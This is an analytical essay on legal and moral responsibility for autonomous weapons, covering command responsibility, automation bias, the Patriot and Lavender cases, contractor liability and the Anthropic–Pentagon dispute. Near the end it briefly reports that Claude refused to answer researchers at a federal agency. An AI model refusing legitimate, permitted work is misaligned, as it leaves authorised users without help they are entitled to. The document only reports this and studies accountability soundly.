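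He also suggests that armies can close gaps in responsibility by redesigning jobs. An army could require an analyst to check each target a machine flags against recent pictures. If the analyst skips the check and a family dies, she has failed in a duty that did not exist before. But she needs enough time and information to do the job. If the army gives her ten seconds per target, it has created a scapegoat, and the people who designed the job are more responsible than she is.

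Wood (2024) thinks philosophers exaggerate the problem. Replying to a later article by Taylor, he argues that one or more people will nearly always obviously bear responsibility for the decision to use a weapon and for everything that follows from it. This is a useful reminder, since people decide to deploy weapons and armies record who gave which order. But "everything that follows" goes too far if responsibility means blame. If an officer launched an interceptor and it shot down an airliner because the manufacturer had falsified its tests, she would have to explain the launch, but the manufacturer would be to blame.

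### Gaps worth having

Danaher returned to the subject in 2022 and argued that some responsibility gaps are welcome. He was thinking of tragic choices, in which every option does serious wrong to someone or sacrifices something important. For example, a doctor has one ventilator and two patients who need it equally. Whatever she does, a patient she could have saved will die, and she may feel guilty for years.

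According to Danaher, people cope with such choices in several ways. They may persuade themselves that there was a right answer. They may leave the choice to someone else, who then has to live with it. Or they may choose and bear the guilt themselves. Leaving the choice to a machine spares that other person, because a machine will not feel guilty afterwards. But this relieves the doctor only if everyone accepts that nobody is to blame for the machine's choice. If the hospital still holds her responsible, she is no better off.

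The same could happen in an air defence battery. Two rockets are heading for two villages of the same size, and the crew has one interceptor left. If the machine chooses which village to defend, no gunner has to remember making that choice. Blaming the crew would probably achieve nothing, provided that they had not wasted the other interceptors and the government had bought a reasonable number.

Sparrow's case of the surrendering soldiers does not involve a tragic choice, because the right thing to do was to stop bombing them. A general who wants to hit a crowded apartment building may claim to face a tragic choice when he could wait until the families have left. Guilt can also be useful, because a gunner who once had to choose between two villages may insist on a second interceptor or better shelters before it happens again.

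## What do commanders and operators answer for?

A commander whose autonomous weapon kills civilians could face criminal charges on two grounds. The first is command responsibility, which makes an officer liable for killings that somebody else carried out if she failed to control her subordinates. The second is a crime of her own, such as ordering an attack on people she knew were civilians. Command responsibility fits machines badly, and a commander who uses an autonomous weapon answers mostly for her own conduct.

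### Command responsibility

Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), sets out command responsibility. Suppose soldiers murder prisoners. To convict their commander, prosecutors must prove that she had effective control over the soldiers, that they committed a crime the court can try, that she knew or should have known about it, and that she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it or have the culprits punished. Prosecutors must also prove that the crime resulted from her failure to control her forces properly.

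Effective control means a real ability to prevent or punish crimes. A colonel may lack it if her soldiers ignore her, and a militia leader with no formal rank may have it. By this measure, a commander often controls a weapon better than a platoon, because she can limit where it flies and for how long, while soldiers may get drunk or desert. But Article 28 of the Rome Statute covers crimes by "forces", which has so far meant people.

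A judge might stretch the word to include drones, but would then have trouble with the next element, which requires them to have committed a crime. Shooting a prisoner is a war crime because the soldier means to kill someone he knows has surrendered. A missile that hits a school has no intent, so it commits no crime that the commander could have failed to prevent. Child soldiers fit the article better. The court cannot try anyone who was under 18 at the time of the crime, but a boy of 16 can certainly intend to kill a prisoner, so his commander could probably still be liable. A judge who agreed with Altehenger and colleagues that a drone can be ruthless would still have to find that it had committed a war crime, which is a much larger step.

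The duty to punish also assumes a human culprit. A commander who learns of a massacre can arrest the soldiers or report them to prosecutors. If an autonomous drone bombs a bus, she can ground it and complain to the manufacturer, but she has nobody to arrest. Even when the culprits are human, courts require commanders to do only what is feasible. In 2018 the ICC's appeal judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose militia had murdered and raped civilians in the Central African Republic. They did so partly because the trial judges had given too little weight to how hard it was to investigate troops in another country.

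Command responsibility still covers the people who use the machine. If an operator deliberately sends a drone into a crowded market, he commits a crime, and his commander may be liable for not stopping him.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a harder case. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of enemy tanks, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The drones then hunt for individual tanks that may not have belonged to the formation, and some of their attacks break the law of war. According to the article, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target could be held liable under command responsibility. She probably could not, unless someone under her command committed a crime. A prosecutor would do better to ask why she launched drones that would keep hunting after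 the formation scattered.

### What "should have known" means

A prosecutor could still defend the charge by citing the weapon's test results. The argument would be that if the commander had read that the weapon sometimes mistakes buses for army trucks, she should have known it would hit a bus.

In *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, a paper on autonomous cyber weapons, Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) warn that the leading judgment supports the opposite conclusion. Tihomir Blaškić commanded Bosnian Croat forces in central Bosnia in 1993, when some of them killed more than a hundred Muslim civilians in the village of Ahmići. The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia sentenced him to 45 years in prison. In 2004 its appeal judges overturned most of his convictions and cut the sentence to nine years.

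The tribunal's statute applied to a commander who "knew or had reason to know" of his subordinates' crimes. The trial judges thought this included a commander who was negligent in not finding out. The appeal judges disagreed and required that information putting him on notice of the crimes was actually available to him, which could include an unread report on his desk.

Malik and colleagues also quote the judges' remark that "the knowledge of any kind of risk, however low, does not suffice". The judges were discussing a different charge, ordering a crime, but their remark is relevant to machines because someone who knows a weapon's error rate knows about a risk.

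The ICC isn't bound by Blaškić, and the Rome Statute's "should have known" standard is broader. In 2009, at an early stage of Bemba's case, ICC judges said that the standard covers a commander who negligently fails to find out what her troops are doing, and that she must actively keep herself informed. An officer who avoids learning of a danger by not reading the manual would have a weaker defence at the ICC than at the Yugoslav tribunal.

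Even the broader wording covers only crimes that a commander's forces are committing or about to commit. If a weapon has hit three buses this week, its commander should expect it to hit a fourth, but that would be an accident rather than a crime. Malik and colleagues add that a system working at machine speed may give no warning before it does harm.

### The commander's own intent

A commander who commits a crime herself is liable even if no subordinate commits one. Filler points out in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that an algorithm, like a rifle, does not intend to kill. In law, the relevant intent has always been that of the person who decides to use force.

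Article 30 of the Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge. A person intends a result if she means to bring it about or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". An officer who sets a weapon to attack everything that moves and sends it into a busy market intends to kill civilians in this sense, even if she would have preferred the market to be empty. She doesn't intend to kill civilians if she launches a well-tested weapon at a tank column and it kills a family in a passing car.

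The difficult cases involve recklessness, which is knowingly taking an unjustified risk. In 2007, ICC judges thought Article 30 covered someone who foresees that a crime may result and accepts it. Other ICC judges rejected that reading in 2009, and in 2014 the court's appeal judges required virtual certainty. Recklessness is therefore usually not enough for a conviction at the ICC. But Article 30 applies "unless otherwise provided", and lawyers still argue about which crimes fall under that exception.

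Other courts have been stricter with commanders, so whether a reckless officer is convicted of a war crime may depend on which court tries her. When the Yugoslav tribunal tried General Stanislav Galić, whose troops had shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo, the judges held that "wilfully" attacking civilians includes doing so recklessly. In the Blaškić case, the same tribunal's appeal judges held that someone who orders an act can be guilty if he is aware of a substantial likelihood that carrying it out will involve a crime.

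Suppose tests show that a weapon attacks the wrong vehicle once in every 50 launches, and that the errors are independent. Any single launch will probably go as planned. But if an officer launches the weapon 200 times, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 per cent. A mistake at some point in the campaign is close to a virtual certainty, though she can't know in advance which launch it will be.

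A court would normally judge each attack separately, so she would probably escape conviction. A general who fires ten thousand shells also knows that some will land in the wrong place, and hardly anyone would call him a murderer for that alone. People would want to know what he did to keep the number down.

### Precautions in attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and tactics that avoid civilian harm, or at least minimise it, and must not attack if they expect the harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. If it becomes apparent that they have the wrong target, they must call the attack off. They must also warn civilians when circumstances permit. The United States and Israel have not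 joined the Protocol, but both accept that customary law requires feasible precautions.

With an autonomous weapon, the commander must do much of this work before launch. She can check that no school stands in the search area, keep that area small and set the weapon to shut down after ten minutes. Filler gives the example of an algorithm trained in cities, where it reliably flags certain behaviour as hostile. In the countryside, the same behaviour may be ordinary. The algorithm works as specified in both places, so the commander is responsible for noticing the change of setting.

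It is harder to see how a commander can call off an attack when she doesn't know what the weapon is about to hit. Pfaff replies that a rifleman cannot recall a bullet either. That is reasonable for a weapon that strikes within seconds, but much weaker for a drone that circles for an hour, because a bus full of people may drive into the area in that time. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so an army that could have fitted a working radio link can hardly claim that recalling the drone was impossible.

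The duty can also favour using the machine. Filler argues that a commander who rejects a more precise AI system for a cruder method she finds more comfortable accepts civilian deaths that she could have avoided. If the AI system is available and properly tested, the rule on choosing weapons seems to support his argument.

A breach of Article 57 of Additional Protocol I is not automatically a war crime. A commander who skips a check and kills a family by mistake has broken the law, but she may lack the intent that Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires. Her army can still discipline her, and her state may have to answer for the deaths.

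### Following orders

Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, a soldier accused of a war crime can plead that he was obeying a superior only if he had a legal duty to obey, he did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. An order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always counts as manifestly unlawful.

In October 1956 an Israeli border police battalion received orders to enforce a curfew on Arab villages by shooting anyone out of doors. Farm workers from Kafr Qasim had left for the fields before the curfew was announced. As they came home, police at the village killed nearly 50 people. In other villages under the same curfew, some officers let latecomers go home. A military court convicted policemen for the killings and rejected their defense that they had followed orders. It wrote that a black flag should fly above such an order, as a warning to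 anyone who receives it.

An autonomous weapon given the same instruction would have fired in every village. It cannot recognise an unlawful order, and if engineers program it to hold fire near hospitals, it is still only following an instruction. Because the weapon could not have refused, the defence in Article 33 is irrelevant to it, but the commander answers for more, since she can no longer count on a sergeant to reconsider her order and refuse it.

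An operator who approves targets can refuse, but he may see little reason to. An order to shoot everyone who is out late is plainly criminal, but a request to approve target number 14 looks like any other item on a list. If number 14 turns out to be a schoolteacher, the operator may not even need to rely on Article 33, because he did not know he was attacking a civilian. What he should have noticed depends largely on how people behave when a machine gives them an answer.

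### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too readily on what a machine reports. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which students monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer that prompted them when something needed attention. The computer was usually right, and the students could still see the instruments, which were always right. When the computer failed to flag an event, its users missed it about 40% of the time, while students without the computer missed about 3% of events. Many users also followed a wrong instruction from the computer even though the instruments contradicted it.

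In a study published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a task closer to military work. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then let them change their answers after advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it slightly, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so we can't infer from the results how trained crews behave in combat. But the results do suggest that a short introductory course could lead operators to rely on AI too much.

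Filler considers it just as wrong to trust an algorithm without questioning it as to order fire on an unverified report. This seems right for a colonel who has a staff and an afternoon to check the output, but it is harsh on a corporal who has ten seconds and sees only a score. Researchers have written since the 1990s about automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too readily, so an army that puts a corporal in that position could have predicted his mistake.

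### The moral crumple zone

The front of a car is a crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator nearest to an automated system can absorb blame in a similar way, protecting the technology's reputation even when the operator may have had little control over what happened.

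One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude. They made serious errors, which many news reports treated as the explanation for the crash. Elish pointed out that years of reliance on automation had left pilots little practice at this kind of flying.

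She did not claim that operators are never at fault. An operator who watches a film while a drone circles a village is to blame for what he fails to see. The metaphor applies when an operator's blame is out of proportion to the control he had.

In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on drone swarms in disaster response, Longo (2026) expects operators to be blamed unless organisations assign responsibility to particular roles beforehand. Filler describes how this can suit senior officers, who may claim they knew too little about a system to answer for it and leave their subordinates to do so. He contrasts this with the United States Navy, which holds a captain responsible for a collision even if she was asleep in her cabin. The Navy may remove her from command because she was supposed to build a crew that could steer safely without her. She has role responsibility for the collision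 even if nobody thinks she caused it on purpose.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is an American air defence system that can detect, identify and engage aircraft and missiles largely by itself. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two aircraft from their own coalition.

On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The battery sent an identification request and got no reply. The battery's crew believed a missile was coming for them and shot the aircraft down, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

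A British board of inquiry found that the crew had followed the rules for self-defence, and traced the deaths to many other problems. The system's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad because they covered weapons from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. Training had taught the crew to react quickly but not to recognise a false alarm. The battery was working alone because some of its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed.

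Soon afterwards, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the radar for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, but nobody was hurt. Then, on 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the system had displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered a battery to ready its launchers but did not intend it to fire yet. The battery was in automatic mode, so the system fired once the launchers were ready.

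In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriots had operated largely automatically and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. That approach might have made sense under a barrage of missiles, but coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over a region with some 60 Patriot fire units. The batteries had potentially millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to occur.

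The law of precautions doesn't help much here, since Article 57 protects civilians and not an army's own pilots. Still, the people who set the criteria and designed the training should have done better, because they had years to work on them. The crew that shot the Tornado had only moments to decide, and disbelieving the machine might have killed them. John Hawley, an army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, criticised both the crews' unquestioning trust in automation, which they had learned from the army, and the army's failure to train them to supervise it.

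Shooting down the second aircraft is harder to excuse, because the army knew from the loss of the Tornado that a Patriot could mistake an aircraft for a missile. The first crew had no such warning. How much blame the officer who left a battery in automatic mode ten days later deserves depends on whether the warning had reached him and whether he could have defended the battery in another mode.

### Twenty seconds for each target

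Patriot crews had to act quickly because missiles move fast, but in Gaza the army set the pace, according to some of the people who did the work. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and Local Call based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a decision-support system called Lavender, which scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Early in the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

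The officers said that the army had approved broad use of the list after checking a sample and finding it about 90 per cent accurate. One said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike and handled dozens a day. This review was mainly to make sure that the target was a man. Two of the officers said that when the target was a junior militant, the army allowed strikes that it expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians.

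The Israeli army denied this account, saying that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". It called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently to confirm that it met the legal requirements. Abraham's sources were anonymous, and outsiders cannot check either version without the army's records. The officers' account is detailed and partly against their own interest, which makes it harder to dismiss, but it doesn't establish how every unit worked.

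If the officers are right, the checks were close to useless. Most of the people the system wrongly marked as fighters were presumably also men, so confirming that a target was male would seldom expose a mistake. A 10 per cent error rate across the whole list would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked. It is hard to say that an officer who spent 20 seconds on a target did everything feasible to verify it if he could have spent an hour.

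He would still have had a choice. He knew the list contained errors and that approval could kill a family, so ignorance excuses him less than it would an operator who believed someone else had already checked. But commanders would have decided how quickly he worked, what counted as a check and how many civilian deaths to accept. They would answer for those decisions under Article 57 as people who planned the attacks. If they knew the expected deaths were clearly excessive, they would also answer for a war crime.

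### What the Pentagon requires

The US Department of Defense sets out its policy on autonomous weapons in *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People who authorise, direct or operate the weapons must use appropriate care and obey the law of war. The directive also calls for realistic testing, training and controls that operators can readily understand.

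The US Defense Department's policy does not ban autonomous weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that the 2012 version did not contain the phrase "human in the loop". Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the military fields them. The exemptions include supervised systems, such as Patriot, that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden attack.

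There is no agreed definition of "appropriate." The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* interprets the standard as requiring that people can understand a system, intervene and override it, and says that accountability stays with commanders, operators and those who design or approve the weapon. Just Security reads it more loosely, as allowing weapons that are not under an operator's constant control, and notes that American diplomats in 2016 described the vagueness as deliberate because the right level of judgment varies with the circumstances. The looser reading fits the directive better, since the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that works without operator intervention after activation. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised policy an inadequate response to the legal and accountability problems these weapons raise.

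Other governments use similar phrases. Britain refers to "appropriate human oversight", and 42 states jointly called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. An operator could not tell from any of these phrases whether 20 seconds is enough.

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* dates the order to 5 June, so the update was due by 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, but it may have revised the directive without announcing it, as it did in April with its doctrine on choosing targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries Bloomberg's account of that doctrine,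 reports that the doctrine envisages systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

The Council on Foreign Relations, introducing an assessment by its fellows Nguyen and Horowitz, says the June memorandum places accountability for AI in the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. But the sentence in the memorandum that makes commanders "responsible and accountable" refers to obligations about free speech, surveillance and the civil liberties of Americans. It does not mention people a weapon kills by mistake, although the memorandum separately requires AI systems to operate within the law.

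Commanders also depend on what their department finds out about its weapons. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in the field, and four said their requirements did not match the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their systems after deployment. Without that monitoring, an officer may launch a weapon without being warned that it has already hit the wrong vehicle elsewhere.

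## What do developers answer for?

A commander can read every test report she receives and still know too little, because the company that built the weapon decided what to test and what to report. If the weapon then kills the wrong people, the company may have to answer for it for one of three reasons. Its engineers may have designed or tested the weapon carelessly. Its managers may have sold it knowing that the buyer would commit crimes with it. Or the law may make the company pay for the harm even though nobody there did anything wrong. Developers deserve blame only in the first two cases. In the third, the company is more like the laboratory director who was on holiday when the tube of poison broke.

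### Careless design

Suppose a company trains a drone to recognise armoured vehicles and tests it only in daylight. An army flies it at dusk, and it destroys an ambulance. The engineers could not have predicted that attack, but they knew that armies fight in bad light and could have found the fault in an afternoon of testing. Developers can run a system through ten thousand simulated battles before releasing it. Parents can't test a child this way, which weakens Sparrow's comparison of programmers to the parents of grown children.

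Nobody can test for everything. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand suggested a rule for how much care is enough, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank. It is careless to leave out a precaution if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the cost of the harm. Suppose testing the drone at dusk would cost $200,000, and without the tests there is a 1 per cent chance of an accident for which a court would award $50 million. P × L is then $500,000, so the company should have run the tests.

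This rule treats deaths as a cost like any other, which many people dislike. It also requires a value for P, which a company that has never flown its drone at dusk doesn't have. But that lack is a poor excuse, since the company could have found the value by running the tests.

Engineers can also be careless in what they tell customers. If they know that the buyer plans to use a city-trained algorithm in the countryside and say nothing, they are partly to blame for the resulting mistakes. An engineer who wrote three memos about the problem is not to blame if her manager kept them from the buyer.

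### The Zyklon B trial

In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from Tesch & Stabenow, a firm that sold Zyklon B, a pesticide that gave off hydrogen cyanide gas. Customers used it to kill lice and rats in ships, barracks and warehouses, and the SS also used it to murder people at Auschwitz. Prosecutors charged the firm's owner Bruno Tesch, his deputy Karl Weinbacher and the technician Joachim Drosihn with supplying the gas while knowing what the SS would do with it.

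The defendants said they had known nothing about the murders. Large orders proved little, because a crowded camp needed a lot of pesticide. But a former bookkeeper testified that he had read a travel report in which Tesch described advising officials to kill Jews with the gas. Nobody could produce the report. The judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, told its members they had to be sure that the SS had gassed Allied nationals with Zyklon B, that Tesch & Stabenow had supplied it, and that the accused knew it was for killing people.

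The court convicted Tesch and Weinbacher, who were both hanged that May, and acquitted Drosihn. The judge advocate had said that even if Drosihn knew about the killings, he was not guilty unless he was in a position to influence or stop the deliveries.

Zyklon B worked as its makers intended, and most customers bought it for a lawful purpose, so the case against Tesch depended on what he knew about one customer. Likewise, if a company sold working face-recognition software to an army that it knew was using it to find and shoot doctors, the case against the company would depend on that knowledge. Drosihn's acquittal would help a junior engineer at the company, though she could still deserve some moral blame for staying once she knew how the army was using the software.

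### Purpose and knowledge

Tesch's lawyers might have found him easier to defend at the International Criminal Court. Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, a person who helps with a crime, including by supplying the means for it, is guilty if he does so "for the purpose of facilitating" it. A businessman could argue that his purpose was to make money and that he would have been just as happy if the customer had never used the gas.

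Lawyers disagree about whether this defence would work. A strict reading requires the seller to want the crime to happen, while a looser one requires only that he mean to give the help and know what it is for. Article 25 also has a rule for crimes by a group with a common purpose. It covers anyone who intentionally contributes while knowing that the group intends to commit the crime. A court could probably have convicted Tesch under that rule, since the SS was such a group.

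National courts can use their own tests. In the 1980s a Dutch businessman, Frans van Anraat, sold Saddam Hussein's government large amounts of a chemical that it used to make mustard gas. In 2005 a court in The Hague convicted him of complicity in war crimes because he had known what the chemical was for. It acquitted him of complicity in genocide because prosecutors hadn't proved that he knew the Iraqi leaders meant to destroy the Kurds as a group.

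Selling weapons is not in itself a crime under any of these tests. Every arms maker knows that its customers will sometimes kill civilians by accident, but such accidents are not usually crimes. The executive of a drone company runs a much greater legal risk if she reads that a customer is deliberately bombing hospitals and then ships the next order. Any charge at the International Criminal Court would be against her personally, because the court tries people and not companies.

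### Suing the manufacturer

Victims can sue for damages without proving that anyone committed a crime. In the United States, however, civil suits against arms makers often fail, largely because of a court ruling about a helicopter hatch.

A Marine pilot drowned when his helicopter crashed into the sea during a training exercise. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch should have opened inwards, since water pressure can hold an outward-opening hatch shut. But the government's contract required a hatch that opened outwards. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that state law cannot make a contractor liable for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions hold. The government must have approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment must have met them, and the contractor must have warned the government about any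 dangers it knew of and the government did not.

The government has legal immunity for many of its decisions, including which helicopter to buy. If people could sue the manufacturer for building what the government chose, the manufacturer would charge more to cover the risk, and courts would second-guess the choice. Contractors have a duty to warn because automatic protection would give them a reason to keep quiet about faults that might lose them the contract.

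Some lower courts went further and protected contractors from almost any suit that arose from combat. In 1992 an appeals court rejected a suit by families of people killed when the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The families had sued the companies that built the ship's Aegis air defence system as well as the government.

The U.S. Supreme Court narrowed this protection in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). In 2016 Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative who worked for a subcontractor of the company Fluor, built a bomb at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, partly with tools he did not need for his job. Nayeb was heading to a crowded race when a soldier, Winston Hencely, stopped him, and he set off the bomb. He killed five people and wounded 17, including Hencely, whose skull was fractured. The army knew about Nayeb's past links to the Taliban when it approved him for work, but its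 investigators found Fluor primarily responsible because supervisors had let him wander the base without an escort.

A lower court dismissed Hencely's suit because it concerned a war zone. On 22 April 2026 the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to revive it. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that *Boyle* protects a contractor sued for doing what the government told it to do, and that Fluor had allegedly broken its instructions. The justices sent the case back without deciding whether Fluor must pay.

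Fluor supplied workers, not weapons, but the reasoning also matters to weapon makers. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that *Boyle* generally gives no protection for a stock model, or for a defect that the government's specifications didn't address. A contract for a targeting system may specify its range, weight and acceptable error rate, but no official approves what each number in a neural network does. If the network learned to recognise tanks by the mud around them, a victim's lawyer could argue that the government never chose that feature. The company would reply that the government accepted the error rate, knowing that some mistakes would happen. Courts will have to decide how precise a specification for a learning system can be.

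Civilians in a war zone would still find it hard to sue. They would need an American court willing to hear the case, and they would have to show that the product was at fault rather than an officer's decision to fire. Most of the evidence would probably be secret. *Hencely* helps only where the harm cannot fairly be treated as the military's own decision.

### What European law leaves out

The European Union has detailed laws on AI and on defective products, but they do little to regulate weapons. The AI Act of 2024 does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private firm. The Act does cover an image-recognition system that a company sells to both an army and a hospital, and a military system that a police force borrows for ordinary law enforcement.

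EU governments wanted to keep control of national security, and the AI Act notes that international law already governs military force. But international law mainly governs how states use weapons. It doesn't require developers to keep the technical records or do the risk management that the AI Act requires for software that sorts job applications, for example.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive has no general exception for weapons. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product, so an injured person does not have to prove that the developer was careless. She must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A judge can order the company to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if the technology is too complex for her to prove one.

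These rules could help a soldier in an EU country whose own air defence battery explodes. They would help him much less if the battery injured him by hitting its intended target, because a weapon is not defective merely for being dangerous. If a family is bombed outside Europe, another country's law might also apply to its claim.

### A product for every purpose

A company that builds a missile knows what its customers will do with it, but the maker of a general-purpose language model may sell the same product to a school, a bank and an air force. Intelligence officers can use the model to summarise intercepted messages or compare reports about a building, and an officer may later choose a target partly because of the results.

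Anthropic, an American AI company, has been in this position with its model Claude, which American intelligence and defence agencies have used since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts and cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, citing Al Jazeera, says the American military reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

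A developer that can't see how its customers use a model will rarely know enough about a particular crime to be complicit in it. Tesch knew what one customer was doing, whereas a model's developer may know only that its customer is at war. But the developer knows a lot about the model. If its engineers have found that the model often invents details when its sources conflict, they should foresee what may happen when somebody uses it to pick targets. They may then be to blame for selling it for that work, or for failing to warn the buyer.

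If a company sells the army much the same model it sells everyone else, the stock-model point in *Boyle* could also make it harder for the company to claim that the government designed the model. But Anthropic made a special version, Claude Gov, for national security customers, so a court would need to ask who chose the feature that caused the harm.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's contracts for Pentagon work always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for what the company called lethal autonomous warfare. At first, these limits did not seem to worry the Pentagon. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

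That autumn, officials told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered similar wording for every Pentagon AI contract. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He said existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

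The Pentagon held that a supplier should not restrict lawful operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the negotiations, said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of the company's technology in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

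On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later noted that these threats treated the company as both a danger to national security and essential.

Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote that they were "very close here".

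Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The law at issue in her court defined the risk as sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and she found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage anything. She also said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

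On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. This time the law covered the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training Claude not to perform certain tasks counted as manipulating it, whatever the company's motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as saying they had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions".

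The evidence for that risk looks weaker than the result suggests. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could change the model after delivery, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains, so the court relied partly on the possibility that the company would train restrictions into a later version. It also cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers at a federal agency. Judge Lin had noted that an agency with a similar complaint, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was using the ordinary commercial model, and that Anthropic had worked with it to fix the problem. But the judges in Washington were deciding whether Hegseth's fear was reasonable, not whether it was correct. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says that the dissenting judge thought this law,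 too, required malicious intent.

The appeals court let the Pentagon act against a supplier without finding the supplier to blame, much as an army may take a faulty weapon out of service without calling it guilty. Judge Lin considered a wider set of measures and concluded that they were a punishment, so it mattered a great deal whether the supplier deserved them.

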